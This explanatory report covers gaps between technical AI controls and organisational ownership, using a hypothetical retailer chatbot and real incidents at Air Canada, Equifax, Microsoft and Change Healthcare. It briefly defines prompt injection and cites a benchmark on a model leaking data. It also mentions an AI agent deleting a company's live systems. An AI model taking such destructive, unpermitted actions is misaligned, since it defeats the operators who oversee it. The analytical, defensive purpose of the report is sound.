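# Incidents that fall between technical controls and organisational responsibilities in AI deployments

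## Controls, owners and the two layers of AI assurance

AI assurance means producing evidence that the controls on an AI system are adequate and operate as claimed. Organisations usually divide this work into two layers. Engineers and testers examine the system itself, while managers, lawyers and auditors examine the organisation around it, including its policies, roles and approvals. Each layer has its own standards and methods. Failures can begin between the two layers, for example when a written rule depends on a software setting that nobody checks against the rule.

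In a hypothetical case, a furniture retailer puts a customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text, which the retailer rents from an AI company. The assistant can look up orders in the retailer's database and pay refunds. The AI company is the *provider*, the organisation that supplies an AI system, and the retailer is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

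A *control* is a technical or procedural measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm. The *technical layer* consists of controls built into or around the AI system, such as permissions, filters, tests and monitoring. At the retailer, the assistant's database account can read only the orders of the customer who has logged in, the refund tool rejects any amount above €100, and a filter blocks replies that contain card numbers. The *organisational layer* consists of the policies, roles, approvals, training, contracts and reviews that govern the people around the system. The retailer's policy requires a member of staff to approve any refund above €100, a supervisor reads fifty conversations a week, and the legal department must agree before the assistant gets a new tool. Every control should have a *control owner*, a named role that must keep it working and answer for it. The head of the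 web platform owns the refund tool, and the finance director owns the refund policy.

Now suppose the finance director lowers the figure in the policy to €50 after a run of fraudulent claims, but the refund tool still accepts €100. The policy is current and signed, the tool works to specification, and both owners have done what their job descriptions require. Neither job description includes comparing the two numbers. That comparison belongs to the join between the layers, where a control in one layer works only if something in the other layer is true.

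### How the work came to be divided

The division is older than AI. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) names three existing practices that audits of language models can draw on. IT auditors assess whether a company's software development and quality management are adequate. Computer scientists test and verify the properties of models. Product certifiers check goods for legal compliance and technical safety before they go on sale. These jobs require different skills, which a single organisation may not have. Independence is another reason for the split, and NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* treats it as best practice to separate the people who build and use a model from those who verify it.

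The *AI Risk Management Framework*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is one of two main reference texts for the organisational layer. NIST released it for voluntary use on 26 January 2023 and is now revising it. The framework lists outcomes for an organisation to reach under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. These outcomes include documented roles, executives who take responsibility for decisions about risk, an understanding of the setting in which a system will work, regular tests, and plans for responding when something goes wrong. Senior management and the board do the governing, and specialists in testing and evaluation do much of the measuring.

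The other text is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and routines an organisation uses to identify and treat its AI risks. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts thirty-eight controls under nine objectives in the standard's main annex. Compliance and risk staff usually build the management system. An accredited outside body can then certify it, typically for three years with an audit each year. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the certificate covers the organisation's process, not whether any particular AI system is safe, lawful or fair.

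Work on the technical layer often starts with a list of threats. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, has issued guidance on agentic AI systems, which plan and carry out several steps with little or no human approval of each one. Lists of this kind include threats such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, and excessive agency, in which a system has more power to act than its task needs. Security engineers check their own system for each weakness on the list. In *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, Iyer (2026) observes that such lists classify threats to a system but do not specify who in a team is responsible for each.

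Tests provide evidence that a list cannot. An evaluation runs a system through a set of tasks and scores the results. In red-teaming, people or other AI systems deliberately attack the system to find out how it fails. In-house engineers or outside testing firms usually do both. Turning a named danger into a test is harder than it looks. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) count at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk and find that almost all go no further than listing risks. The three, who work at the auditing firm Eticas, take one risk all the way to a grade.

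Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade the risk that a model leaks personal data, using published benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. In the scenario, someone enters an email address into the model's working context, and the model later reveals it to another party. The model disclosed the address in 0% of trials when the tester gave it no example to follow, in 51% after one example of a model disclosing such data, and in 84% after three. Fixed thresholds convert those rates to severities of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5, and the worst severity sets the grade, an E. An average would have hidden what a deployer most needs to know, that the model often discloses the address after only one example. The same taxonomy entry also lists contamination between customers as a way for data to leak, but it has no test for this yet and shows an empty slot in its place.

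A finding like this would matter a lot to the furniture retailer, but the grade describes only a model. The organisational layer determines whether anyone at the retailer reads the grade and has the authority to narrow the assistant's access to the database.

The two layers overlap, particularly in NIST's framework. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) includes an outcome under the manage function that requires both a mechanism to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use and people who hold and understand that responsibility. NIST also notes that people in charge of one part of an AI system's life often lack full sight of, or control over, the other parts, so later decisions can undo good intentions at an earlier stage. It recommends gathering knowledge of the context before deciding whether to go ahead, and using the govern function to connect technical work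 to the organisation's principles. Each organisation decides which role should make that connection. Users of the framework may also choose among the outcomes, and NIST states that the actions are not a checklist.

### An early proposal for linking the layers

Within months of ChatGPT's launch, Mökander and colleagues proposed three kinds of audit. A *governance audit* examines the provider as an organisation: its procedures, incentives and quality management, and who is responsible for what. A *model audit* tests the language model after its initial training and before anyone builds on it. They suggest testing at least its performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness, and how easily an attacker can extract training data from it. An *application audit* examines a product built on the model, such as the retailer's assistant. The auditor checks that the product's purpose is lawful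 and fits the uses the provider intended, then assesses the product's effects on users before launch and continuously afterwards.

They argue for having all three because each kind of auditor can detect only some risks. An auditor reviewing an organisation cannot foresee every risk that will appear once a system is used in a complicated environment, and one testing a general-purpose model cannot try every use other companies will make of it. Discrimination is their example of a harm that the model audit misses, because what counts as unjust discrimination depends on context and jurisdiction. A model auditor can find bias in the training data but can say little about whether a given hiring tool will treat applicants unlawfully.

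They stated explicitly that the audits give effective assurance only when coordinated, and they specified what information should be shared. The model auditor's report on limitations goes to the application auditor, who checks whether the product's developers took account of them. Logs of the product's effects go back to the provider, which should use them to redesign the model and correct its documentation. The governance auditor checks whether the provider has a process for taking in this feedback. In the retailer's case, a model auditor might report that the model tends to accept customers' claims to be staff. The application auditor would then check whether the refund tool relies on the model to identify who is asking.

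Mökander and colleagues recognised the problem of the join early on and assigned one part of it, the provider's handling of feedback, to a particular auditor, but they left other parts open. Their article excludes from its scope the questions of who should conduct the audits and how to ensure that somebody acts on the results. It does later discuss five kinds of body that might do the auditing: private firms, a government agency, an industry body, non-profit organisations and an international organisation. None of them has the task of passing findings from one auditor to the next and confirming that they arrived, although the proposal allows for a different organisation at each level.

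The larger omission is the deployer's own organisation. In this design, governance audits are for providers. Mökander and colleagues considered extending them to the companies that build on a model, but decided that this would be difficult to implement because there are so many of them. The application audit covers the deployer's procedures only in part, by checking that plans exist for monitoring and for reporting failures. It also requires the least access of the three types of audit, and the auditor can often work from the system's inputs and outputs and public information about it. An auditor with only that access could watch the retailer's assistant pay an €80 refund and see nothing wrong, because the €50 limit is in an internal policy.

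This choice was defensible in 2023, because the proposal had to be practicable and a full review of every shop with a chatbot would not have been. But it leaves the best-known early scheme for joining the layers strongest on the provider's side and weak on how a deployer's rules relate to its settings.

### Proposals since

More recent work has tried to close the gap between the two layers. Some of it compares standards using crosswalks, which are tables that pair the clauses of one standard with those of another. Other work adds something between the layers.

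Iyer, an independent researcher, places policy frameworks such as NIST's above the engineering manager and threat lists such as OWASP's below. The manager has to decide who owns a risk, what should trigger an alarm and who may reverse a change, and according to Iyer neither kind of document covers these decisions. Iyer proposes assigning owners to the places where components connect as well as to the components themselves. These include the agreed behaviour of each outside tool, the chain of actions an AI agent takes, and the boundary where one team's software uses the output of another team's AI.

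Iyer supports this analytically, scoring model teams against a set of failure scenarios without observing real teams. The main result, that the most serious uncovered failures arise at boundaries between teams, depends on the premise that teams running AI agents today lack named owners for those boundaries. Iyer says so, and reports that the result no longer holds when the premise is reversed. To support the premise, Iyer matches six types of failure to six public incidents. One is Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which an automated debt-recovery process treated averaged income estimates as exact. Iyer acknowledges that it involved no learned model. The six chosen cases show that such failures happen, but not how common they are.

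*CEDAR-42001* (2026) presents a method for connecting the two layers for AI in physical machines such as cars. The method takes one finding at a time from an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, with its evidence, and adds a separate diagnosis of assurance without changing the auditor's verdict on conformity. The paper applies the method retrospectively to a documented incident involving a Cruise robotaxi. This is a reasonable first demonstration, though the method might not have flagged the problem before the incident.

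*LAAF* (2026), a layered accountability framework for applications built on language models, relates ISO/IEC 42001's controls on matters such as roles and third-party relationships to its own mechanisms. It also warns that accredited certification to the standard began only in 2024–2025 and that little is known yet about how organisations have adopted it.

Official bodies have not settled how to allocate responsibilities either. In May 2026 NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere to discuss incidents with what it calls super intelligence (SI), covering attacks on such systems and harms from their misuse or malfunction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the November bulletin that announced the resulting report, still lists clarifying responsibilities across model developers, deployers and users as future work.

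The furniture retailer could pass every check its advisers recommend. A certification auditor finds that the refund policy has a date, a signature and an owner. A red team spends a week trying to extract more than €100 from the refund tool and fails. The assistant still pays €80 refunds that the policy requires a member of staff to approve, and neither check detects this because neither compares the tool's behaviour with the policy.

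## What makes a gap unowned

The mismatch between the retailer's €50 policy and its €100 refund tool persists because nobody is responsible for comparing the two figures. Making someone responsible would help only if that person also learned when a figure changed and could act on it. An *unowned gap* is a duty that is needed to prevent or limit a harm, but that no role holds together with the knowledge, authority and means to carry it out.

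A role therefore owns a duty only if its holder has four things. The first is the *duty* itself, which means the organisation expects the holder to do the work and has told them so. The second is *sight* of the problem, which means the holder receives the information that reveals it in time to act. The third is *authority*, the recognised right to make the necessary decision, such as lowering the tool's limit or suspending refunds. The fourth is *means*, the time, staff, money, skill and system access needed to carry out the decision.

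One role must meet all four conditions for the same duty whenever that duty falls due, though its holder can depend on other people. For example, the head of the web platform could get sight from an automatic notice sent by finance and means from two engineers, provided that the notice arrives and the engineers have to follow the instruction. If a supervisor sees the problem, a director has the right to decide and an engineer knows how to change the code, but nothing connects the three, then no single role meets all the conditions.

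The definition should also cover only duties that the organisation could have identified beforehand, because after any accident somebody can describe a task that would have prevented it. Comparing the two refund figures qualifies, since the retailer had written both down.

### Removing one condition at a time

Suppose the retailer assigns the comparison to the head of the web platform, who hears about every policy change, is allowed to change the tool's limit, and has an engineer free to do it. The duty now has an owner, but if any one of these three conditions were missing, the €80 refunds would return, for a different reason in each case.

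People who know about a gap don't act on it when they have no duty to. A web developer reads the new policy on the staff intranet and remembers that the tool accepts €100. She has permission to change the setting, and it would take her ten minutes. But keeping the figures aligned is not her job, and she assumes that finance agreed an exception for the assistant.

When the person responsible for a check lacks sight of the information it depends on, they still carry it out but get the wrong answer. The head of the web platform's job description includes comparing the tool with the policy, but finance sends policy changes only to shop managers and the call centre. Every quarter he compares the tool with his old copy of the policy, finds €100 in both and records a match. An auditor who asks for proof that the control operates will receive the records of these matches.

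The supervisor who reads fifty conversations a week could have the duty instead. She spots an €80 refund in the first week and knows it breaks the rule. She has no authority over the tool, so she files a request with the web team, which ranks it below work on the Christmas sale.

Even senior staff can lack the means to close a gap. The head of the web platform knows about the mismatch and approves a lower limit the same day. But the contractor that maintained the refund code is no longer under contract, and nobody on staff can change the limit or disable refunds without taking down the ordering system.

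The customer's bank statement looks the same in every version, but the repair could be a new line in a job description, a corrected mailing list, a transfer of authority or a maintenance budget, depending on what failed. Naming an owner fixes only the version in which nobody had the duty.

### Failures that resemble an unowned gap

A missing control is an unowned gap only if no role is in a position to notice that it is missing and supply it. Suppose the refund tool had no upper limit, but the finance director had considered one, could have ordered it, and decided that the likely losses were too small to justify it. The risk then had an owner, who accepted it.

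A control can also fail under a competent owner. The head of the web platform might have everything he needs and still type 500 where he meant 50. Having a second person check the number would help, but moving the duty to someone else would not.

Cases where two teams rely on each other are harder to classify. If finance and the web team both have the comparison in their job descriptions, and each skips it because it assumes the other will do it, the duty has two capable owners who failed to coordinate. If finance's procedures assume that the web team checks, and the web team's assume that finance does, neither has the duty and the gap is unowned. Staff would probably give the same explanation in both cases ("we thought they did it"), so an investigator has to check what the company assigned to each team.

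A gap whose named owner cannot act, like the supervisor with her request in the queue, is unowned unless some other role meets all four conditions. It differs from a duty with no named owner mainly in being easier to miss, because a reviewer who checks only that every control has an owner will find the supervisor's name and move on.

The computer scientist Sommerville gives a similar list for systems that combine people and machines in *Models for Responsibility Assignment*. A responsibility may be assigned to nobody, assigned to someone who hasn't been told, or assigned to someone without the competence or resources to discharge it. The holder may also be overloaded, have no backup when away, or lack management authority over the people whose work they need. Sommerville says unassigned responsibilities are most common where designers considered only what normally happens, not exceptions.

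Most items on Sommerville's list fit the four conditions, and the point about backups is why the conditions must hold whenever the duty falls due. The list also includes duplicated responsibility, but there it means that two people both act and may produce inconsistent information, which is the opposite of each waiting for the other. It has no separate entry for someone who knows the duty but never receives the information that should prompt action.

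### Matching responsibility to control

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a monograph on AI agents that write and change software, argues that organisations should hold people responsible only for what they can control. After an incident, organisations often blame the engineer who approved the action, was monitoring the system or happened to be on call. If that engineer could not have stopped the action, blaming them does not give anyone a way to prevent the next failure.

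Jarmak treats authority, access, tooling and time as separate requirements. An engineer may have permission to cancel a software release but no access to the records that would show why it needs cancelling. A command to undo a change may exist, but an irreversible action may be complete before anyone has had time to weigh the evidence. The proposed check is to test the powers of each role the organisation calls accountable, using the role holder's everyday account rather than an administrator's. If a role has responsibility for something it can't control, the organisation can either give the role what it lacks or move the responsibility to whoever already has the control.

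Jarmak acknowledges that the evidence for this practice is thin. It consists of a conceptual paper and interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features, and neither measures failure rates in software work. No such measurement is needed to show that a person without the power to stop something cannot be relied on to stop it, but one would be needed to show how often companies rely on such a person or how much harm the check prevents.

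The check misses duties that nobody holds because it starts with the roles an organisation has named, and the retailer has named no role for the comparison. Jarmak adds interviews in which the interviewer starts with an action and asks who could have changed or stopped it at each stage. An interviewer who started with an €80 refund could find that nobody has been assigned the comparison. Control alone does not determine who should be assigned it, since the web developer could fix the setting in ten minutes but has no duty to do so.

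### Three ideas about blame

Philosophers and social scientists have described several related problems under similar names. Most of their work concerns who deserves or receives blame after a harm, while the four conditions concern who was in a position to prevent it.

The term "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Its premise is that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through a manual that specifies how the machine will behave. The operator is then responsible for its normal use, and the manufacturer for its defects. A machine that keeps learning during use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither party can predict its behaviour or fairly be blamed for it.

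Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a costly missed meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen that particular decision. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

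This does not describe the retailer's problem, because the refund tool learns nothing and anyone who looked at the two figures could have predicted the €80 refunds. Unpredictable behaviour does not rule out ownership either, because a fixed limit in the tool holds whatever the language model writes. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of their dangers, but treats this as a separate issue. It is central to unowned gaps, because the duty to warn can be assigned to a role.

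*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) treats the gap Matthias describes as one of four, and calls it a gap in culpability. The other three are gaps in people's ability to explain their actions to one another, in public bodies' ability to explain decisions to citizens, and in "active responsibility". A gap in active responsibility arises when people who design or use AI are unaware of their obligation to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to meet it. This is the closest of the four to an unowned gap, but it depends on people's shortcomings, and the retailer's staff could all be conscientious and well trained and still leave the two figures unmatched. The paper also observes that responsibility gaps can arise without learning machines, for instance in bureaucracies.

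That observation has a longer history in political theory, where Thompson (1980) called it the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson rejects the usual answers, which hold either the highest-ranking official or the whole group responsible. He would judge individuals by whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

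Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, extends the argument to large organisations. He argues that officials cannot excuse themselves by saying "someone else would have done it", because everyone else could say the same and nobody would be responsible. He also finds that even when blame is distributed fairly, the individual faults can add up to much less than the disaster. Those who knew about a defect in an organisation, he adds, may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known. In such cases, sight and authority, in the terms used here, belonged to different roles.

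Either problem can still occur without the other. Hundreds of people may contribute to a disaster that one capable safety officer had the duty and the power to prevent, so there are many hands but no unowned gap. An unowned gap can also arise without many hands, as in the retailer's case, which needs only two departments.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can be wrongly blamed for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over it. The name refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

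Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Press reports blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running.

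The operators had a duty to keep the core cool and the authority and means to run the pumps, but they lacked knowledge they needed because an indicator was missing from the control room. Elish shows convincingly how blame can settle on a role that meets only some of the conditions, and she names designers, managers and regulators who also shaped the outcome. She says she is not trying to explain the accident's causes, so she does not establish which of these people, if any, had the duty, knowledge and power to install the indicator. A moral crumple zone also requires an accident and someone to blame, whereas the retailer could go on paying €80 refunds for years without either.

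Recent writing on AI agents still mostly focuses on blame. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that agents can now act with serious consequences faster than institutions can attribute responsibility or remedy the harm. They insist that an agent's decision to delete a company's live systems results from permissions a human defined and a deployment a human authorised. This is a good answer to anyone who blames the machine, but it leaves open whether any of those humans was supposed to check that the permissions suited the deployment.

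### A chatbot and an airline's refund policy

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how a ruling on liability can leave the question of ownership unanswered. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, sought a partial refund from the airline. The chatbot on Air Canada's website had told Moffatt that a traveller could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two flights for about C$1,640 in total and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the request.

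Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

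The ruling establishes that Air Canada had a duty to its customer and explains how the company failed to meet it. It does not identify who inside the airline had to keep the chatbot's answers consistent with the fare policy, and Rivers did not need to find out. Air Canada gave him no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the decision does not show whether the chatbot used a language model.

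The facts fit several explanations. A web editor might have had the duty and the means to perform it, but missed the contradiction. The chatbot team might have had the duty but never received the bereavement rules. Or the fares department might have looked after the page while the web team looked after the chatbot, with nobody responsible for comparing the two, as at the furniture retailer. Only the first would be a failure by a capable owner.

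In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Someone at the airline therefore presumably had the authority and means to correct the answer once a customer had pointed it out, but there is very little evidence about duty or sight before the complaint. So although *Moffatt* is a clear example of a failure between a policy and a system, it is only a possible example of an unowned gap.

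### Does the chief executive own everything?

A chief executive answers for the whole company, so it might seem that no gap is ever unowned. This view has some support in NIST's framework, which calls for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and in some rules that make a named senior person accountable. A chief executive also has the authority to order almost any change and, through the staff, most of the means to carry it out.

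The chief executive of a large company usually doesn't know that a gap exists. The head of the furniture retailer has no idea that the refund tool accepts €100. For Thompson, ignorance does not excuse an executive who was negligent in not knowing. Executives can be blamed for a subordinate's mistake they didn't foresee if they should have expected mistakes of that kind. The head of the retailer may therefore deserve some blame for the refunds. But the executive still doesn't know about the problem, and the assistant will keep paying refunds until somebody who does know can intervene.

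Sommerville distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. *Consequential responsibility* determines who takes the blame or credit for an outcome, and *causal responsibility* determines who or what must make something happen or prevent it. A security officer may answer for all aspects of a building's security, while a janitor has to check every two hours at night that the doors are locked. If nobody has the task of checking the doors, making the security officer answerable for the building does not ensure that they are locked. A gap is unowned when nobody has been given the causal responsibility, or when its holder cannot carry it out.

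Counting the chief executive's general responsibility as ownership would also make the concept useless. The comparison would then have had an owner even before the retailer assigned it to someone, although only assigning it stops the refunds.

The objection succeeds in some cases. The proprietor of a shop with five employees may have personally written the refund policy and set the tool's limit, and would then meet all four conditions. The head of a large company can also come to meet them by reading and understanding a memo that describes the mismatch. The gap then has an owner, and doing nothing about it becomes an ordinary failure by someone able to act.

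Chief executives also have a duty to arrange the organisation so that capable people hold the other duties. Thompson calls responsibility for an organisation's structure "design responsibility", and doubts that adding it to existing officers' job descriptions would be enough. He would appoint specific people to look for structural defects and make or recommend changes. They would need enough independence to resist pressure and enough inside knowledge to know where to look. He admits that these requirements conflict, because the people who know an organisation best tend to depend on friends inside it.

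## Controls that exist in policy but stop working

The furniture retailer's refund tool never enforced the €50 limit, but other controls work when installed and fail later. Suppose the filter that blocks replies containing card numbers runs on an outside service with a yearly subscription. The renewal notice goes to a manager who has left the company, and the subscription ends. When the assistant's software gets no response from the service, it sends each reply unchecked. Customers notice no difference. The retailer's list of controls still includes the filter, and the weekly count of blocked replies is zero, as it was in most weeks when the filter worked.

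A *lapsed control* is one that an organisation wrote into policy and put in place, and that has stopped working while the organisation still relies on it. Auditors would call this a failure of operating effectiveness, since the design was sound. Controls often lapse because the work of maintaining them looked too small to assign to anyone. Installing a filter is a project with a budget, a deadline and someone who reports that it is complete, but keeping the filter running may mean renewing a subscription once a year, and nobody gets credit for that when nothing goes wrong. If no role includes this maintenance, the gap exists from the first day but does no harm until something expires, someone leaves or the surrounding software changes.

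Official inquiries into two large security breaches, at Equifax and Microsoft, describe the process in unusual detail. Neither breach involved AI.

### The patch notice at Equifax

Equifax, one of the largest consumer reporting agencies in the United States, keeps files on people's borrowing and sells reports to lenders. Its Patch Management Policy named three roles for an application: a business owner, a system owner and an application owner. The system owner had to apply patches, which are software makers' fixes for known flaws.

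*The Equifax breach report* (2018), a Surfing Complexity blog post on the congressional inquiry, describes how Equifax responded after a flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications, became public on 7 March 2017. The US government's computer emergency team alerted Equifax the next day. On 9 March Equifax's vulnerability team used an internal mailing list to ask application owners to install the patch within 48 hours.

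Nobody at Equifax installed the Struts patch on ACIS, a system dating from the 1970s that included an online portal for consumers' disputes. Equifax scanned for the flaw, but in a directory that did not include the portal. The company also lacked a complete inventory of its software, so staff could not look up which applications used Struts.

A second control had failed long before. Equifax monitored encrypted traffic for signs of data theft, which required a valid digital certificate, a file that one machine uses to prove its identity to another and that expires on a set date. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), the company left an expired certificate unrenewed for 19 months and so could not see data leaving during the attack. More than 300 of its certificates had expired, including 79 for monitoring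 business-critical domains. To security staff, a monitoring device that has stopped inspecting traffic looks much like a quiet network, so the absence of alerts gave nobody a reason to check.

Equifax's policy relied on an application owner and a system owner to make sure that patch notices led to patched servers. Committee staff asked Graeme Payne, a former senior vice president in Equifax's IT organisation, who held those roles for ACIS. "I don't believe there was any explicit designation of application owners", he replied. He said much the same about the system owner, though he guessed at who would have filled each role. The vulnerability team knew about the flaw but relied on others to fix it. The infrastructure staff Payne suggested could probably have applied the patch, but he knew of no formal decision that made it their job.

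Attackers used the flaw to enter ACIS more than a month after the notice. Equifax had not separated that system from unrelated databases on its network, so the attackers could reach those as well. The breach affected 148 million people, or 56% of American adults.

The committee's Republican staff investigated for 14 months and reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents. They concluded that Equifax lacked clear lines of authority in its IT management, which led to an "execution gap between IT policy development and operation". The chief security officer and the chief information officer were in separate reporting structures, so a patching rule written by one executive's staff had to be carried out by the other's.

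The evidence about the empty roles comes largely from Payne, who had a personal interest in the matter. Equifax had dismissed him, ostensibly for failing to forward the notice, and he told the committee that no sound process could depend on a senior vice president passing every alert to people three or four layers down. Surfing Complexity notes that the committee does not seem to have interviewed the employees he mentioned, who might have considered themselves owners. The post also criticises the House report for hindsight bias, because it lists faults without explaining how they arose or whether ACIS was typical of the company. Some of the faults had ordinary explanations. For example, Equifax began bringing ACIS up to the payment-card industry's security standard around August 2016 and planned to finish a year later, but the work fell behind because the system was so complicated.

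These criticisms are fair, but the link between Equifax's policy and its servers was still very weak at best. An internal audit in 2015 had already found that the company was not patching systems in time, and it later missed a 48-hour deadline by more than a month. Payne's account implies that there was no link at all, which is harder to establish without testimony from the people responsible for the servers.

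### Microsoft's signing keys

When someone logs in to a Microsoft email account, an identity service issues a token, a short digital statement of who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens in other people's names. Cloud companies therefore *rotate* their keys, bringing in a new one at intervals and no longer accepting the old one, so a stolen key works only for a limited time.

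Microsoft had automated key rotation for business accounts and intended to do the same for consumer accounts, where staff still rotated keys by hand and infrequently. It planned to retire one consumer key, created in 2016, in March 2021. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, reports in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft postponed the key's removal because of unforeseen difficulties in hardening the consumer systems. Then, after a major cloud outage in 2021 that Microsoft linked to the manual rotation process, the company stopped rotating consumer keys altogether, and the 2016 key continued to work.

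Somebody at Microsoft must have decided to pause rotation, and that may well have been a sensible response to the outage, but the company had no reliable way of ending the pause. Rotation in the consumer system was still not automated by the time of the intrusion, and the relevant teams received no automated alerts about the age of their active keys. In its account, the board doesn't identify any role responsible for restarting rotation or setting a deadline for doing so. The pause could easily become permanent because everybody had noticed the trouble caused by rotating a key, and leaving the keys alone had no visible effect for two years.

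In May and June 2023 the hacking group Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese state, used the stolen key to forge tokens and enter the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

A consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes, but that control had also failed. At customers' request, Microsoft had created a common service that listed the active keys for both consumer and business accounts. The company did not adequately update the development kits that programmers used to check tokens, so some applications, including email, accepted a business user's token even if a consumer key had signed it. The new service had removed a condition on which the existing control depended, much as the finance director's new figure did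 at the furniture retailer.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion when it noticed unusual access to its mailboxes in mid-June. It reported this to Microsoft, which invalidated the key later that month. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also advised Microsoft's leaders to consider holding back new features until security had substantially improved, so that the two would not compete for resources. This suggests that security lacked resources as well as attention.

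"Culture" is a vague diagnosis that does not identify who was responsible for monitoring the age of the keys. The board's comparison with other large cloud providers is more useful. Before the intrusion, those companies already maintained security controls that Microsoft did not, so the board's criticism is less open to the charge of hindsight than the Equifax report is.

Nobody has established how or when Storm-0558 obtained the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, and in September 2023 it published the one it considered most probable, that the key was stolen from a file saved during a system crash. It soon realised that it had no evidence that such a file contained the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. The halt in rotation explains why a key from 2016 could still open mailboxes in 2023, though not how the key was stolen. Retiring the key on schedule would have prevented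 this attack regardless of when the theft took place.

### One portal at Change Healthcare

A company's controls can also fail to cover businesses it acquires. Microsoft bought a networking firm in 2020 and gave one of the firm's engineers corporate credentials, without detecting that Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's device. The group used that access to enter Microsoft's network in 2021. A much more disruptive case followed UnitedHealth Group's purchase of Change Healthcare, which carries claims and payments between American pharmacies, doctors and insurers. CBS News' *UnitedHealth data breach caused by lack of multifactor authentication, CEO says* notes that UnitedHealth completed the purchase in October 2022.

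UnitedHealth required multi-factor authentication throughout the company, according to Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024). With this control, users need both a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. In 2022, Change Healthcare's own experts were publishing articles that urged the health-care industry to adopt such measures.

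One of Change's remote-access portals nevertheless accepted a password alone. UnitedHealth's chief executive told a House subcommittee that criminals used compromised credentials to enter through this portal on 12 February 2024 (Witty, 2024, *Testimony of Andrew Witty*). They moved through Change's systems, copied data, and nine days later released ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment to unlock them.

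In his written testimony, Witty doesn't explain why the protection was missing or name anyone who had to apply the group's rule to Change's systems. At a Senate hearing he said only that the portal "unfortunately and frustratingly" lacked it. Roll Call attributes such failures to staff who lack the discipline to enforce the rules, but other explanations fit equally well. UnitedHealth might have missed the portal when it listed the systems it had bought, which would clearly suggest that nobody held the duty to protect it. A manager might have granted the portal an exception, in which case the risk had an owner who accepted it. Or the second login step might once have worked and then lapsed after an update. Only this last case would strictly be a lapsed control, and it wouldn't clearly suggest that nobody held the duty.

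UnitedHealth cut the connections to Change's data centres to stop the ransomware spreading, which also cut off customers. Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand, and small medical practices struggled to pay their staff. By late April UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to health-care providers in early payments and interest-free loans, and at the start of May Change was still processing payments at about 86% of its level before the attack. Witty said the stolen files could cover "a substantial proportion of people in America", and a Bloomberg Government report was titled *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*. The American Hospital Association (2024) called the attack the most consequential in the history of US health care.

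The findings come from congressional hearings at which the main witness was the company's own chief executive, so they are weaker evidence about ownership than those of the other two inquiries. In an opening statement published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2024), a committee member described multi-factor authentication as relatively basic and told UnitedHealth that the company had failed. Lawmakers asked why the portal lacked it, but neither that statement nor Witty's identifies who should have added it.

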